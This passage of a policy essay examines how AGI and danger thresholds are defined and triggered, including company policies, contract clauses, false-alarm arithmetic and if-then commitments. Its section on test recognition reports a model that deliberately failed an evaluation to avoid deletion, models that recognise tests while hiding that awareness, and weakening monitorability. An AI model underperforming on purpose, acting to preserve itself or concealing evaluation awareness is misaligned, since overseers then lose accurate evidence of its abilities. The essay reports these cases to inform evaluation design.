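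Anthropic's chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision on its risk assessments. The board and the trust that helps to govern the company see the assessments afterwards, and have to approve them only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' AI already poses. The policy sensibly bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. However, a full outside review is compulsory only when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, though the trust can also request one. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the research threshold, so the requirement for outside review depends partly on the company's own judgement about the threshold, which is the judgement that most needs checking. It is also unclear which model, if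 any, became "highly capable" on 10 November, when the company crossed the threshold because of its overall pace.

In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed that developers and independent evaluators form a consortium to coordinate the testing of leading systems and the response to worrying results. A company would then have less control over who tests its models. The consortium would still need definitions precise enough for its evaluators to apply in the same way.

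### How did OpenAI and Microsoft plan to recognise AGI?

For OpenAI and Microsoft, billions of dollars depended on such a definition. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how, under their original agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is far too vague for a contract. According to documents The Information reported on in 2024, the companies had agreed in 2023 that AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors.

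The reported wording requires only the *ability* to generate the money, so this is not strictly a threshold on effects, even though accountants can count profits. The companies could still have argued about whether a system that had not yet earned the money qualified. The label would also have depended on prices and market power, so a mediocre system with a monopoly might have counted as AGI when a brilliant one with low prices did not.

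In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by the company. This addressed a conflict of interest, because OpenAI could gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft could gain from disputing it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 whatever the panel decided. In February 2026 the companies confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed.

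The arrangement seems to have ended two months later. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, though the companies did not say so. OpenAI described the new terms as simpler and more predictable. Both companies knew the technology well and had strong reasons to get the definition right, but they chose to use calendar dates instead.

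### Can both camps claim the same system as a victory?

The Forecasting Research Institute will settle its expert panel's AGI forecasts by a majority vote of the panel. A vote always produces an answer, and no company can block it. But panellists would be judging their own forecasts, and someone who had predicted 2050 might look harder for flaws in a system that appeared in 2035.

The institute's definition is one of the most careful, but its article on the survey gives two versions of it. The main text compares AI with a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote requires AI to beat "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. A system that is better than nine in ten professionals but worse than the best might meet only the first standard.

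Imagine an AI system in 2032 that beats the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the tasks in 95% of desk occupations. It is much cheaper than human workers, cannot do physical work, and has earned its maker $30 billion in profit.

| Definition | Is the imagined system AGI? |
|---|---|
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Perhaps, depending on how much physical work counts |
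| Able to generate $100 billion in profits | Arguably, if future profits count |
| Meets the standard in every mainly non-physical occupation | No, because five in every hundred are missing |
| Does virtually everything top humans can do | No |

A futurist who had predicted AGI by 2032 and a specialist who had predicted that it would take decades longer could both truthfully claim to be right, the futurist by citing the first definition and the specialist by citing the third. Longer definitions help, but because the third includes the word "every", a single occupation that AI cannot perform could postpone AGI indefinitely.

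Both sides could avoid much of this by testing a definition in advance on a dozen imagined systems like this one. If the two sides classify the systems differently, the definition isn't ready. The exercise would take an afternoon, and it would be much harder to do honestly after a real system had appeared and people had money or reputations at stake.

### How many alarms would be false?

Even a perfectly clear threshold needs a test, and tests make mistakes. Suppose that evaluators examine 20 AI systems, of which 2 have really crossed a threshold. Their test catches 90% of the systems that have crossed and wrongly flags 10% of those that haven't. On average it gives

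2 × 0.9 = 1.8 true alarms and 18 × 0.1 = 1.8 false alarms

So a test that is right nine times out of ten produces alarms that are right only half the time, because systems below the threshold are so much more common than those above it. A pass is far more reliable, since on average only 0.2 of the about 16.4 systems that pass have crossed the threshold.

A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's.

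| Rule | True alarms (out of 2) | False alarms (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Raise an alarm if either test flags the system | 1.98 | 3.42 |
| Raise an alarm only if both do | 1.62 | 0.18 |

Requiring both tests to be positive makes nine in ten alarms correct, but misses almost a fifth of the real crossings. A government could use the "either" rule for minor steps, such as a closer examination, and the "both" rule for drastic ones, such as blocking a release. In practice, two tests often share weaknesses, so the second adds less than it does in the table.

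The same alarm will also convince one camp much more than the other. Someone who thinks that half of the 20 systems have crossed the threshold expects 9 true alarms and 1 false one, so a given alarm is 90% likely to be right. Someone who thinks that only one system in a hundred has crossed should think it is only about 8% likely to be right. The two can agree on how accurate the test is and still reasonably react to its result in opposite ways. A trigger avoids this if both accept the test result as the condition for acting, whatever they believe about the system.

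### What if the AI recognises the test?

Evaluations are meant to show how a system will behave in real use, but a system that can tell it is being tested may behave differently. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score, because a good score would have led to its deletion. It also reports a UK AI Security Institute test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

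A model that recognises a test may still do its best, but the possibility that it underperforms weakens the most reassuring results. If half of the systems that have crossed the threshold recognise the test and underperform, the test catches 45% of crossings instead of 90%. It still produces 1.8 false alarms but only 0.9 true ones, and the chance that a system that passes has actually crossed the threshold rises from about 1% to about 6%. Repeating the test wouldn't help, since the same systems would recognise it again.

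Evaluators can sometimes spot the problem by reading a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

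Models may recognise when they are being tested, which is a good reason not to rely on capability tests alone. A model's behaviour during a test can't change how much computing power its training took or undo an accident. Regulators can use inputs such as computing power to decide which systems to test, and test those systems harder. If the effects later turn out worse than the tests implied, regulators know that the tests were too easy or that the systems recognised them as tests.

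### How can people with different timelines agree on a plan?

An if-then commitment ties an action to a threshold before anyone reaches it. A company or government commits to do Y if a model can do X. People who expect X next year and people who expect it in thirty years can sign the same commitment, because the second group doesn't expect to have to do Y for a long time.

The trigger usually has to come well before the dangerous level, since safeguards take time to build. If preparation takes L months and the measured capability doubles every D months, the trigger should be no higher than

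dangerous level / 2^(L/D)

Suppose AI hacking ability is measured by an invented score that is now 1 and becomes dangerous at 512, nine doublings away. The fast camp expects the score to double every 4 months and reach the dangerous level in 3 years. The slow camp expects it to double every 2 years and reach that level in 18. A safeguard takes a year to build and costs $1 billion a year to keep running. The table shows when the safeguard would be ready under each plan.

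| When the government starts building | If the fast camp is right | If the slow camp is right |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Ready 2 years early | Ready 17 years early |
| When the score reaches 16 | Ready 8 months early | Ready 9 years early |
| When the score reaches 64 | Ready just in time | Ready 5 years early |
| When the score reaches 512 | 1 year late | 1 year late |

If the slow camp is right, starting now wastes $17 billion, while waiting for a score of 64 wastes $5 billion. If the fast camp is right, the safeguard arrives in time whether work starts now or at 64. But the trigger at 64 leaves no room for error. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, and a government that learned the score only every six months could start six months too late. With the same delay, a trigger at 16 would still leave two months to spare, though it would waste $4 billion more than the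 trigger at 64 if the slow camp is right.

Researchers at RAND developed a method called robust decision making that does this on a much larger scale. Analysts test a plan against hundreds or thousands of possible futures to find the conditions in which it fails, rather than asking which forecast is most likely. Here they would find that the trigger at 64 fails whenever the safeguard takes longer than three doublings to build. The two camps could then argue about construction times, which engineers know something about, rather than the nature of intelligence.

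Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a related method that grew out of Dutch water management, arranges actions in a sequence. Planners work out when each action will stop being enough, which other actions will still be possible at that point, and what to watch in the meantime. For the hacking score, a plan might look like this:

1. Now: train inspectors, agree on the test and have companies keep records. These steps are cheap and useful on either forecast.
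2. At a score of 16: start building the safeguard.
3. At 64: require an outside test before any release.
4. At 512: allow only vetted users until the safeguard has passed its own tests.

If the score stops at 10, the government never goes beyond the first step, and the slow camp has conceded very little. If it reaches 16 in sixteen months, as the fast camp expects, the government doesn't need an emergency meeting to decide what the score means.

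### What happened without agreed triggers in 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its ability to hack. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found from public evidence that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Restrictions triggered by the ability itself would have come on time, about seven months earlier than restrictions scheduled by extending the trend.

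Anthropic doesn't seem to have had such a trigger. None of the four thresholds in its current policy is about hacking, so the restriction apparently rested on the company's judgement. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned nineteen days after that, on 1 July. The Lawfare article on American licensing of AI models argues that a licensing system now exists in practice, although that June's presidential order disclaims any licensing requirement. Because the testing framework is still secret, outsiders can hardly tell which ability worried officials or what had changed by the time the models returned.

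Wilkinson and colleagues recommended in March that governments prepare crisis powers with "pre-defined trigger conditions", subject to democratic accountability, and draft treaties that already contain agreed red lines. They doubted that rapid international progress was possible before a crisis. The June order shows that one government can act within days without waiting for a disaster, though it did so without agreed trigger conditions. The order doesn't weaken their point about international agreement, because the United States acted alone.

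### Do thresholds move when someone reaches them?

Critics often object that companies will redefine a threshold as they approach it, and they can cite many changes in the changelog of Anthropic's policy. The first version, in 2023, had a threshold for AI that could copy itself and survive on its own. In 2024 Anthropic turned this into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more tests instead of stronger protection, explaining that these abilities were less dangerous than it had assumed. It added a threshold for AI research the same year, split it in two in 2025, and revised it in April and July 2026. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it also dropped its commitment to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did.

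Anthropic's most awkward revision, in July, made clear that the research threshold is not crossed if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. This ruled out one way of crossing the threshold a week before the date by which METR thought a crossing plausible. Anthropic's reason makes sense, because the threshold is meant to detect acceleration that feeds on itself, and the company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic also declared the threshold met four months later, which it is unlikely to have done if its only aim had been to avoid crossing it.

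Fixing a threshold permanently doesn't work either, as the EU's number shows. A danger is very difficult to define properly before anyone has seen it. A reasonable compromise would be to let developers propose changes but delay them, perhaps for a year, while they report their results against both the old and new versions. Readers could then see whether a change affected the conclusion. Anthropic's board has to approve changes, and the company publishes the differences, but a new version can take effect on the day it appears.

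### Can the warning come too late?

Joy feared that the last step to self-replication might be sudden, and the same concern applies to triggers for AI. The formula for setting them assumes a steady doubling time, but that time will shorten if AI speeds up AI research. In the invented example, the trigger at a score of 16 gives twenty months' warning when the score doubles every four months, but only ten when it doubles every two. The safeguard would then be at least two months late, and eight months late if the government learned the score six months after the fact.

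Anthropic tried to leave a margin of this kind in its original policy, which included a sixfold buffer between the models the company tested and the dangerous level. It dropped the fixed number in 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. This was honest, but uncertainty about the right margin is a reason for a larger one, at least where the first steps are easy to take.

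Earlier triggers cannot fully answer the objection, because they work worst when progress accelerates sharply, which is what the fast camp fears most. Governments can reduce the danger by starting immediately on the measures that take longest, such as hiring people who understand the technology or passing laws that give inspectors access, and keeping triggers for measures they can introduce within weeks. The slow camp has little reason to object to the early measures, since most of them would also help with the ordinary accidents and misuse it expects.
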